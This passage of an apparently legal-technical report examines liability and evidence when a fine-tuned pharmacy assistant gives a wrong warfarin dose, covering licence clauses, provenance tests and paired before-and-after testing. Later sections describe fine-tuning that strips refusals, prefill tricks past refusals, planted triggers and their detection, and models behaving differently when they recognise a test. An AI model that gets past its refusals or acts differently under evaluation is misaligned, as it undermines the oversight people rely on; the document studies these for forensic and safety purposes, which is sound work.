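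OpenAI also checks the training data and the finished model. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file because too many examples broke OpenAI's usage policies. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, such as self-harm and illicit activity, and blocks it if it fails too many tests in any one category.

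B's assistant would probably pass these checks because its training conversations are harmless and none of the categories clearly covers a wrong answer to an innocent question. A model that has lost refusals can also pass. Zhang, He and colleagues could use the GPT-4.1 model they had weakened through OpenAI's service, so it presumably passed.

OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their purpose. This is sensible advice, and it also helps OpenAI argue that testing the assistant was B's job.

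Passing a safety test may not count for much in court. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings had produced a model that passed OpenAI's tests and later one that failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One complaint is weak evidence, but a developer that relies on a pass can expect questions about how stable the test was.

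The records may also be incomplete by the time the patient sues. Microsoft logs only whether a model was deployable, without the detailed results. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI had to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions for legal requirements and other agreements. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas. If a similar rule applied to B and B closed its account, the pharmacy conversations could be deleted before anyone asked for them.

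Amazon also monitors some customised models after deployment. Automated classifiers look for harmful content, and no human reviews the conversations, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. The classifiers could catch a customer misusing a model but are unlikely to catch a model giving a wrong dose.

With downloaded weights, A can't refuse a fine-tuning job or test the finished model. With a hosted model, A can check for problems and may prevent harm, but the check also gives the patient another argument against A. American courts can hold a company liable if it takes on a safety check to protect other people and does it carelessly. A would reply that it only undertook to look for certain kinds of harmful content. That seems the better argument, unless A advertised the check as something more.

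### Who pays in the pharmacy case?

Suppose again that a jury awards the patient $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to A, 60% to B and 10% to the pharmacy, with joint and several liability. The table shows what each company pays in the end if courts read the clauses as broadly as A would like.

| Terms between A and B | Who pays the patient first | A's final cost | B's final cost | Pharmacy's final cost |
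|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | A or B | $300,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| A excludes its liability, as Moonshot AI does | A | $300,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| A excludes its liability, as Moonshot AI does | B | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| A also has an indemnity, as NVIDIA does | A or B | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Any of these, but B is bankrupt | A | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

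The patient receives $1 million in every row. Excluding liability helps A when the patient collects from B, because B then can't recover A's share. The indemnity helps A when the patient collects from A instead. Neither helps A if B has no money, and none of the three licences requires a fine-tuner to carry insurance.

Courts may also read the clauses more narrowly. Many American courts let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the contract is clear about it. The indemnity in the 2026 agreement covers "any claim by any third party" but doesn't mention NVIDIA's negligence. If a court decided such a clause did not cover A's own fault, A would still bear its $300,000 after paying the patient.

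B could not avoid the indemnity by keeping its changes in a separate adapter. An adapter might not count as a derivative, because the agreement's definition excludes works that "remain separable" from the model. But the indemnity also covers use of the original model, which the adapter needs to run.

Hosted services can be just as one-sided. In the May 2025 agreement, customers had to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to the applications they built, while OpenAI's indemnity covered only intellectual property claims. The agreement capped most other liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap did not apply to indemnities. If B had paid $20,000 in fees over that period, it could have owed OpenAI up to $1 million over the warfarin injury, but could have recovered no more than $20,000 on most of its own claims under the contract.

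OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, still limit the indemnity for a model's outputs to intellectual property. A customer loses even that protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features. So OpenAI might have to defend B if the assistant copied someone's leaflet about warfarin, but not if the assistant gave the wrong dose.

### When is a model card an adequate warning?

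A useful warning may protect A better than a disclaimer, because A could then rely on B as an informed intermediary. The obvious place for it is the model card, the document in which a developer describes its model.

Much of what developers now publish is too general to count as a warning. An "as is" clause does not identify any danger to B. In its card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use, but that advice would suit almost any software. OpenAI's gpt-oss card is more specific, warning that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get around its refusals. But B is not an attacker and may not realise that harmless training can have a similar effect. For one Mistral model, the European Open Source AI Index found only a card that pointed to a company blog post.

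A statement about intended use isn't much better. Under OpenAI's current terms, its services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But the same document contains terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, in which OpenAI tells users to exercise independent professional judgment about patients. A patient's lawyer would surely point out that OpenAI sells a product for medical use and therefore expects it.

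An adequate warning would identify the specific danger and tell B how to test for it. For example, A could report that its model started answering dosing questions after fine-tuning on 500 ordinary customer-service chats, and that some answers confused tablets with milligrams. It could also publish 200 dosing questions for fine-tuners to run on their own models. The ski-binding manufacturer gave its rental shops similarly practical instructions.

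The test questions would be more useful to B than the error rate from A's own trial. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints fine-tuned from two base models and found that fine-tuning lowered safety and made test results less consistent. A's error rate might therefore be a poor guide to B's model.

Even a good warning may not reach B, especially if B starts from someone else's derivative. NVIDIA's 2026 agreement requires people who redistribute a model to pass on the licence and certain notices, but not the model card. Naming rules can help. ConductAtlas quotes a Llama licence that requires any derivative's name to begin with "Llama 3", so a later fine-tuner at least knows whose card to look for. Lineage records on hosting platforms could also identify the original model.

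A will also find it hard to show that it actually and reasonably relied on B if B is an anonymous downloader. If A offers the model through a hosted service, A knows who B is and can make B confirm that it has read the warning. But if A's staff then learn that B's assistant fails dosing questions and that B plans to launch it anyway, A can no longer reasonably rely on B.

The rule also fits fine-tuning poorly, because it assumes that the buyer will pass the warning on to users. A patient can do nothing with a warning that a model's refusals are fragile. B needs to test and repair the model, and courts should probably treat A's reasonable reliance on B to do that as enough to satisfy the rule. Even so, a warning might not defeat a design claim. If A's model already gave the five-tablet answer and A could have fixed it, mentioning the problem in the model card would not make the model safe.

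### Small fine-tuners and hosting platforms

A small company like B usually can't negotiate any of this. Customers accept Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* by clicking a button or by using the service. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* also applies to "any modified version" of the weights the lab publishes.

B can have trouble getting a fine-tuning job accepted even when its customers and data are legitimate. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had permission to change Microsoft's content filters but still couldn't train its model, because the checks had flagged violent examples it needed for a classifier.

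B's main bargaining power is its choice of base model. It can avoid giving the developer a broad indemnity by choosing Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 3 instead of a model under NVIDIA's agreement. It has to check the exact version because, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open weight AI model licenses*, some Mistral models have a different licence that prohibits commercial supply without a separate agreement.

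Moving away from a hosted service is harder, because B can't take the weights with it. As of July 2, 2026, OpenAI no longer accepted new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The service stops taking new jobs altogether in January 2027. If B discovers a dosing error after that, it can add a filter or withdraw the assistant, but it can't retrain the model there. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for GPT-4o, but only to companies that became customers by March 31, 2026, and it plans to retire the deployed models a year after that date.

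Hosting platforms can add their own terms. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, using another company's model may also mean accepting that company's licence. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* offers a Mistral model under NVIDIA's older licence while also listing Apache 2.0, and states that NVIDIA did not develop the model. A company that uses the model there may have to indemnify NVIDIA and preserve the guardrails, obligations it would not have if it downloaded the same weights from Mistral under Apache 2.0 alone. B should therefore keep a copy of the terms that applied where and when it obtained the model.

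Open-weight developers could also use platforms to gain some influence over fine-tuning they don't run themselves. The Kimi K3 licence requires businesses that sell access to models, including fine-tuning, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could use those agreements to make large hosts test customers' fine-tuned models, although the public licence does not require such tests.

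## How can it be proved which base model a derivative came from?

The patient in the pharmacy case can see the pharmacy's name on the chat window and may find out that B supplied the assistant, but nothing on the screen identifies A. Without A's name, the patient can't sue A over an inherited fault, and no expert can check whether the base model already gave the five-tablet answer. If B wrongly blames A's model, A must clear itself by showing that B started from another company's model, or from a copy of A's model that someone else had already altered.

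### Two disputes from 2026

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer intercepted the tool's internet traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and quickly blocked it again. Within hours Lee Robinson, a vice president, confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that Cursor should have disclosed it. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 legitimately, through a partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

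Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Robinson put the base's share of the total compute at about a quarter. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training, or about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold. Undisclosed bases can therefore be a problem with large modifications as well as small, quick fine-tunes.

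The second dispute began on January 1, 2026, when Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the Korean start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, denied the claim and showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reports. Ko's company later revised its analysis and withdrew its technical conclusion.

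Cursor's base model was discovered because of an oversight, which an injured person can't count on. Upstage could answer within a day because it had kept records of its training.

### What the platforms record

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model and the method used to make it, such as fine-tuning or merging. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. Some lineages span nearly 40 generations, so a fine-tuner may be many steps removed from the company that trained the original model.

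The trees include only the relationships that people chose to log. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storing related models compactly, found that only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 had usable information about a base model. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Original models, which have no parent to name, account for few of these gaps, since the paper classed 99.6% of the models as fine-tuned.

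A completed tag can also be wrong, because users often copy these entries from other repositories or edit them carelessly. Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that their model cards were about half as long on average.

Another clue is the model's configuration file, which lists its type and dimensions so that software can load it. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that developers found DeepSeek's name in the configuration of Rakuten AI 3.0 within hours of its release in Japan. It also says that readers questioned a "100% Saudi Model" from the company Humain because it was exactly the same size as MiniMax's M3. Liu's *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026) reports that Humain has since confirmed it built on MiniMax's model.

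Matching configurations are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that one model was derived from another. A company can copy another model's published architecture and train its own weights from scratch, which Kim said was legitimate.

Software can use the same clues to fill in missing tags. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no statement of how their makers had derived them. Their program predicted the missing entries from configuration files and other tags, which raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788. The program always makes a prediction, however weak the evidence. That is fine for finding models to investigate, but a court should prefer a method that can return no result.

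### Component inventories

Software companies often supply a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product and their versions. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models. An SPDX file can link a model to its training data and to the model it descends from. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors and a section for the model card. B's bill of materials could therefore name A's model, its exact version and supplier, and the set of pharmacy conversations.

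Neither format requires B to fill in these fields or includes a check that the entries are true. If B copies a wrong parent from Hugging Face, the inventory will repeat the mistake in a more official-looking form. Ajibode and colleagues see the missing information as a critical barrier and expect AI inventories to remain theoretical until someone can recover that information reliably. The pharmacy could help by refusing to buy an assistant without a complete inventory.

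### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature protects a model's files against undetected changes. It works in four steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. It puts the hashes in a list.
3. The developer signs the list with a secret key.
4. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

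Some signing services, such as Sigstore, also tie the signature to an account and record it in a public log with the time.

A valid signature proves that the files are exactly the ones the key holder signed. This would matter if an expert found a hidden trigger in B's copy of the base model. If the copy still matches A's signature, the trigger was there when A signed the files. If it doesn't, someone may have tampered with the files on their way to B.

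The signature does not prove that the signer trained the model, that the model is safe, or that a particular server is running it. It is also not valid for a fine-tuned model, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. B can sign its derivative together with a statement that B started from A's files, but that signature proves only that B made the statement.

If B used a separate adapter, a matching hash can still identify the base model without statistics, because the product contains A's original file unchanged. Even after full fine-tuning, some blocks of weights may be the same as in the base model. Lan and colleagues hash each block separately to find exact duplicates, and an expert witness could do the same.

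### Comparing the weights

If a court orders B to hand over its model, an expert can compare the weights directly with A's:

1. Line up the corresponding layers of the two models.
2. Calculate how similar their weights are.
3. Repeat the calculation for a known derivative of A's model and for several unrelated models.
4. Conclude that B's model is a derivative only if its result resembles the known derivative's and clearly differs from the unrelated ones.

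The third step is easy to skip, and the accusation against Upstage shows what can go wrong without it. Ko compared the LayerNorm weights of Solar and GLM. These weights are a small set of numbers that scale the signals inside each layer. Their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, was as high as 0.99.

LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and fairly close together, so almost any two models score highly. Suppose one model has the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is

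(0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99) / (0.81 + 1.00 + 1.21) ≈ 0.987,

although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1). The similarity is now −1, which correctly shows that the patterns are opposite. This corrected measure is the Pearson correlation.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied both measures to Ko's pair, to the known GLM derivative INTELLECT-3, and to Microsoft's independently developed Phi.

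| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the corrected measure, Solar resembled GLM no more than Phi did. Sionic AI rightly adds that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question, since they make up a tiny fraction of the model. Upstage's training records were better evidence that Solar wasn't derived from GLM.

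*modelDNA* (2026) describes a public tool that compares a sample of each model's weights and reports either how consistent they are with a shared origin or that the evidence is insufficient. The tool produced no false positives on its two sets of test models, but its developer chose the thresholds to achieve that, so its error rate on other models could be higher. Anyone can repeat a comparison with the same version of the tool, which would help a court if the two sides' experts disagree.

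Merging makes the ancestry more complicated, but an expert who has all the parents can often still work it out. Suppose someone combines two models fine-tuned from the same base. If W₀ stands for the base's weights, M for the merged weights, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the changes made by the two fine-tuners, a simple merge satisfies

M − W₀ = aΔ₁ + bΔ₂.

Each weight gives one such equation, and only a and b are unknown. Values of 0.7 and 0.3 would show how much of each fine-tuner's change went into the result, though not which change caused the injury. *modelDNA* also estimates the parents' shares in a merged model. If one parent is private, the expert may identify only the other.

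Distillation is harder to detect with this comparison, which will correctly identify the model B started from but miss the teacher. Heavy retraining is a separate problem, because the weights move further from the base as training continues. Humain reportedly trained MiniMax's model on more than a trillion further tokens, so an expert testing that model should use similarly retrained models as the known derivatives in step 3.

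### Planted fingerprints

A base developer can also prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint in its model before release, which means training the model to give a rare answer to a secret question. Later, the developer puts the question to a suspected derivative, and to some unrelated models to check that the answer isn't a coincidence. The developer only needs to be able to ask the suspected model questions, so the test could work on an assistant that runs on B's servers.

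Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out several weaknesses in planting a mark in the base model. Doing so changes the model's training and may make it perform worse. The marks often don't survive ordinary customisation well, and most methods offer no guaranteed level of confidence. Marking also can't help with a model that its developer has already released without a mark.

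A fingerprint is much like a hidden trigger, which brief further training can sometimes remove. Merging models could weaken a fingerprint, and distillation would probably not carry it over unless the secret question appeared in the training data. A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence about a model's origin.

The fingerprint's presence is better evidence, but only if the question stayed secret. Anyone who learns the question can plant the same answer in an unrelated model and make A look responsible. A could guard against this by depositing the question and answer with a third party before release. A would also need several fingerprints, because using one in open court reveals it.

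### Comparing the answers

Nikolić and colleagues developed a test that needs neither the weights nor any preparation by the base developer. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's habits, even on text that has nothing to do with its new job:

1. Choose a large number of random openings whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".
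2. Give each opening to the suspected derivative and the suspected parent, and record the next token.
3. Calculate the share of openings on which the two models agree.
4. Do the same with control models, which do similar work but are certainly not the parent.
5. Check that the suspected parent agrees with the derivative significantly more often than every control model does.

The raw share of matching openings means little without the controls, because the most similar pair of pre-trained models in one of the team's collections matched on 64% of openings.

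Suppose B's assistant agrees with A's model on 480 of 1,000 openings, and with the closest of ten control models on 400. Overall agreement is 44%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.44 × 0.56 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The observed difference of 0.08 is about 3.6 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur in roughly one in 6,000 trials. The test adjusts for the number of controls, and with ten controls its strictest threshold is 1 in 200, so this result passes easily. If the closest control had agreed on 460 openings, the difference would be less than one standard error and the result would not pass.

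The team tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion weights. When the team used it with 3,000 openings to pick the parent from a list, its picks were correct 90% to 95% of the time (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives (recall). When the team instead tested for one suspected parent, precision rose to nearly 100% and recall stayed about the same.

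In the pharmacy case, a positive result would therefore be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the patient already suspects A's model and the test confirms it, a mistake is unlikely. But the test misses 10% to 20% of real derivatives, so a negative result doesn't rule out A's model. A would do better to obtain records showing that B used another base.

Using more openings found more of the true derivatives, but it also picked up weak resemblances between unrelated models, which lowered precision. The choice of controls matters even more than the number of openings. When the team used only four randomly chosen controls on its more varied collection, precision dropped below 10%.

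An expert testing B's assistant should therefore include other pharmacy and medical models among the controls. Otherwise the test might detect only that both models were trained on text about medicines. The statistical threshold doesn't protect against this error, because it limits only the effect of chance.

Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can hide a model's real parent. The published error rates assume that the fine-tuner isn't trying to defeat the test, and they come from models far smaller than many commercial ones. A distilled model's answers might resemble those of its teacher or its own base model, or might not clearly resemble either. A merged model could resemble more than one parent.

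Standing instructions and other settings can also change an assistant's answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test designed to recognise a model despite such differences. The test needs the suspected base model's probabilities for each next token, but only ordinary text from the product. It too assumes that the supplier doesn't know the specific questions in advance.

The methods suit different situations:

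| Method | What the expert needs | After merging | After distillation | After heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Both files | Usually fails | Fails to find the teacher | Usually fails |
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Can estimate shares if all parents are available | Finds the student's base, not the teacher | Gets weaker as the weights drift |
| Planted fingerprint | Access to the product and a secret question | May fade | Probably disappears | May disappear |
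| Comparing answers | Access to the product, the suspected parent and good controls | May point to several parents | Ambiguous | Misses more derivatives |

The patient could begin by asking odd questions through the chat window, if the pharmacy's filters allow them, and comparing the answers with those of the suspected base model. A match might persuade a court to order B to disclose its weights, which the expert could then compare directly with the base model's.

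### The minimum record

Good records would make most of this testing unnecessary. For the pharmacy assistant, a court would need at least the following:

| What to keep | Contents | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, source, download date and hash of every file | Whether B started from A's release or an altered copy |
| Training data | The conversations themselves, with their origin and hashes | What B taught the model, and whether another model wrote the examples |
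| Training settings | Method, number of passes, learning rate, random seed and software versions | Whether an expert can repeat the training |
| Resulting models | Saved checkpoints and the final weights, with dates and hashes | Which files came out of which training run |
| Deployment | Model version, standing instructions and filters in use on each date | Whether the expert is testing what the patient used |
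| Custody | Who held the weights at each stage and who could change them | Who had the opportunity to introduce a fault |

The files matter as much as their hashes, because a hash can confirm that a surviving file is the right one but can't be used to reconstruct a deleted model. Repeating the training may not recover the exact weights either, because small rounding differences between computers can add up. The retrained model should still resemble B's model much more closely than an unrelated model would.

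After the injury, B could write a record that favours itself, so at least some of the dates should come from someone else. A download log, a cloud company's invoice or an entry in a public signing log would help. B could also publish a hash of the whole record on the day it releases the assistant, which would expose later changes without revealing any patient's conversation.

If B fine-tunes the model on A's servers, B can't compute hashes of the weights, but it can keep its data, the settings it chose, the job number and the exact name of the base version. A has to preserve the rest, including the fine-tuned weights and a record of any update it makes to the service. The pharmacy should log which version answered each question, because B may have replaced the assistant several times between the patient's question and the lawsuit.

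## What testing shows whether a fault came before or after fine-tuning?

An expert who has both A's base model and B's derivative can use paired testing to show whether both give the five-tablet answer or only B's does. This works well for many inherited faults and lost safeguards, but it can mislead when a fault comes from combining a particular base model with a particular set of data.

### Hacker and Holweg's rule

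Hacker and Holweg would base liability directly on this comparison:

- If the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, only the company that modified it is liable.
- If the unmodified model does produce it that often, the original provider is liable.
- If the original model and the modification both contributed, both companies may be jointly and severally liable.

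Their example is a chatbot that decides who is eligible for car insurance. If the base model already discriminates against some customers, its provider is responsible. If the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning, they conclude the problem must be in the fine-tuning data. They make an exception if the provider failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations.

The rule is easy to apply and will often give the right answer, but the conclusion about the data doesn't always follow. In the hardest version of the pharmacy case, B's conversations are accurate, so an expert could search them for a mistake and never find one.

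Whether a result is statistically significant also depends on how many questions the expert asks. Suppose A's model gets 0.4% of dosing questions wrong. An expert who asks 100 questions has a 67% chance of seeing no errors and so clearing A. An expert who asks 5,000 would expect to see about 20 errors. A court should find out how large the test was before accepting that a base model was sound.

Hacker and Holweg want the companies to share the testing. The base developer would test its model on standard benchmarks and publish the results. The fine-tuner would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it, and someone would run identical tests on both models and analyse the differences. Small companies could use a consequence scan, a code of conduct and documentation templates instead, but their liability would stay the same. That looks like a bad deal for B, which would save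 the cost of testing but have little evidence for its defence.

### Running a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the expert should keep everything except the weights the same:

1. Choose the questions and define a failure before seeing any answers.
2. Give both models the same questions, standing instructions and settings.
3. Have the same graders score all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
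4. Record the result for each question as well as the totals.
5. Repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the examples, and test each resulting model.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council trained five versions of each model with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. The expert can therefore find out whether B's assistant has a fault by testing only that assistant, but needs more than one training run to find out whether B's data would normally cause the fault.

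Grading can distort the result even more. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards. It detected no change in English, so a company that tested only in English would have missed the rise in Korean. That rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean.

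Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but their estimates ranged from 6.0 to 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. The classifier's flag rate on harmless Korean questions was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model, so it may have been reacting partly to a change in style. A member of the team had earlier read several sets of answers and found no significant rise. An expert who relied on the classifier alone could have made the damage look more than twice as large as the lowest of the three readers' estimates.

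Both teams also ran controls that would be useful in a dispute. Nikkumbh and colleagues changed the weights at random by the same amount as the training had and found no rise in flagged answers, so the size of the change can't explain the damage by itself. The Canadian researchers trained a Llama model on its own answers to the training questions instead of on people's answers, and its safety fell much less. B could try the same with its pharmacy questions. If A's model stays accurate after training on its own answers, something about the pharmacists' answers probably caused the problem, not the training procedure.

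### Two base models and one set of data

An invented example shows what a simple paired test can miss. B puts 5,000 dosing questions to A's model before and after fine-tuning. It then repeats the test on a comparable model from another developer, C, which it fine-tunes on the same pharmacy conversations with the same training settings.

| Base model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Increase |
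|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.4% (20) | 3.1% (155) | 2.7 points |
| C's | 0.4% (20) | 0.9% (45) | 0.5 points |

An expert who tested only A's model would blame B's training for all 2.7 added points. But the same training adds only 0.5 points to C's model. The extra increase in A's model is

(3.1 − 0.4) − (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.2 points.

The 3.1% therefore consists of 0.4 points that were there before fine-tuning, 0.5 that arise on either base model, and 2.2 that come from combining A's model with B's data. If the four test results are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2 points runs from about 1.6 to 2.8. The interval would be wider if it included differences between training runs.

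The 2.2-point difference doesn't prove that A's model is defective, because C's model might be unusually robust. B could find out by fine-tuning several more base models. A's model is unusually fragile if most of them get worse by about 0.5 points, and ordinary if most get worse by about 2.7. B could also train A's model on another pharmacy's conversations, to see whether the problem comes from pharmacy conversations in general or only from B's.

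The same training never affects two different models in exactly the same way. A learning rate that changes one model only slightly may change the other a lot, so the expert should try a range of settings.

The calculation also assumes that all 20 of the original errors survived. Suppose that fine-tuning corrected ten of them and introduced 145 new ones. The total is still 155, but errors that A's model already made account for only 0.2 of the 3.1 points. An expert can see this only by keeping the result for each question. McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used, uses those results to compare the number of answers that went from right to wrong (here 145) with the number that went from wrong to right (ten). If training had made no difference, the two numbers would be about equal.

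Some researchers are trying to measure each stage's contribution without training extra models. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have behaved if one stage of its training had never happened. If θ stands for the final weights, θ₋ₛ for the weights the model would have had without stage s, and γ for its performance on a question x, the effect of the stage is

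γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ).

The method estimates θ₋ₛ, the parameters the model would have had without training stage s, from a detailed record of the training, including the learning rate at each step. In experiments on classifying images and detecting toxic text, it identified the stages that had taught a model misleading patterns.

These scores can't simply serve as percentages of blame. If an error depends on both A's training and B's, removing either stage removes the error, so each stage scores 100% and the total is 200%. B also wouldn't have the record of A's training that the method requires.

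### When a refusal hides the fault

If A's model refuses every dosing question, anyone relying on a paired test would blame B for every wrong dose the fine-tuned version gives, even if A's model already had the same confusion about doses and its refusals kept the test from detecting it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study of its own gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the released model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After they trained it not to refuse and taught it more biology, it scored higher than human experts. The extra biology training accounts for some of the gain, but the original zero plainly didn't measure what the model knew.

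If A's model refuses to answer the dosing questions, an expert could train a copy of it to stop refusing, using examples unrelated to medicines, and then ask the copy those questions. If the copy confuses milligrams with tablets, the confusion was probably there already. The extra training might have caused it, though, so the expert should also try other ways past the refusal, such as writing the first few words of the answer and letting A's model continue, or asking it to choose between two doses. If A's model makes the same mistake every time, A would find it hard to argue that the test method caused it.

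### Rare faults and hidden triggers

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Surgeons have the same problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule for this. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

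(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an assistant answers 5,000 dosing questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, an assistant that passed the test could give up to about 60 wrong answers a year if it answered 100,000 such questions. If the test had only 200 questions, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%.

The rule applies only if the questions are independent and resemble the ones patients ask. Testing 50 questions in 100 wordings each gives B much less evidence than testing 5,000 separate questions. The American standards agency NIST warns in *New Report* (2026) that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or get the uncertainty wrong.

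The 3/n limit also gives no protection against a hidden trigger that the questions don't contain. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way of making some rare faults easier to find. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The method exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to the scores:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before).

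If fine-tuning raised the score for the word "five" from 1 to 2 and α is 1, the amplified score is 3. The expert then uses the amplified scores to generate the model's answer.

Goodfire tested amplification on a small Llama model after fine-tuning it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On one unrelated question, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries without amplification and once in 30 with it. In a model with a planted trigger, amplification raised the rate of the hidden behaviour from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50, even though the testers had not used the trigger. The method finds faults but exaggerates how common they are, so an expert would still need ordinary tests to estimate the rate.

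Amplification is better at finding what B added than what A passed on. If a trigger was in A's model and B's training left it alone, the two models' scores are almost the same, so there is little difference to amplify. A could use the method before release to compare successive versions of its own model. B couldn't use it on most hosted models because the method needs the scores from both models.

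An expert can also use AI agents that write their own questions as they search for differences between two models. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes this method, which may find rare differences that a fixed list of questions would miss. An expert who has the weights can examine the changes to them directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the changes behind planted behaviours are concentrated in a few directions in the weights, which makes them easier to isolate.

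Models may also behave differently when a question looks like part of a test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This could distort a paired comparison. If A's model answers obvious test questions more carefully than real ones, and B's training on real chats removes that difference, B's assistant will look worse than the base model even if both would give patients the same answers. Using anonymised questions from real patients should reduce this problem.

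### Keeping the base model available

Nobody can run a paired test once the developer has retired a hosted base model or updated it without changing its name. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store where developers would deposit unmodified reference versions of their models. They consider this practical because the weights take up only gigabytes or terabytes. Depositing the training data would be impractical because of its size and sensitivity.

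Hacker and Holweg would use a legal presumption to encourage developers to deposit their models. If a developer had not deposited its model, a court could presume that the model was defective or the developer at fault, and the developer would have to prove that the model does not produce the harmful output. The developer could do this without publishing the weights, for example by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Hacker and Holweg accept that the presumption would need new legislation.

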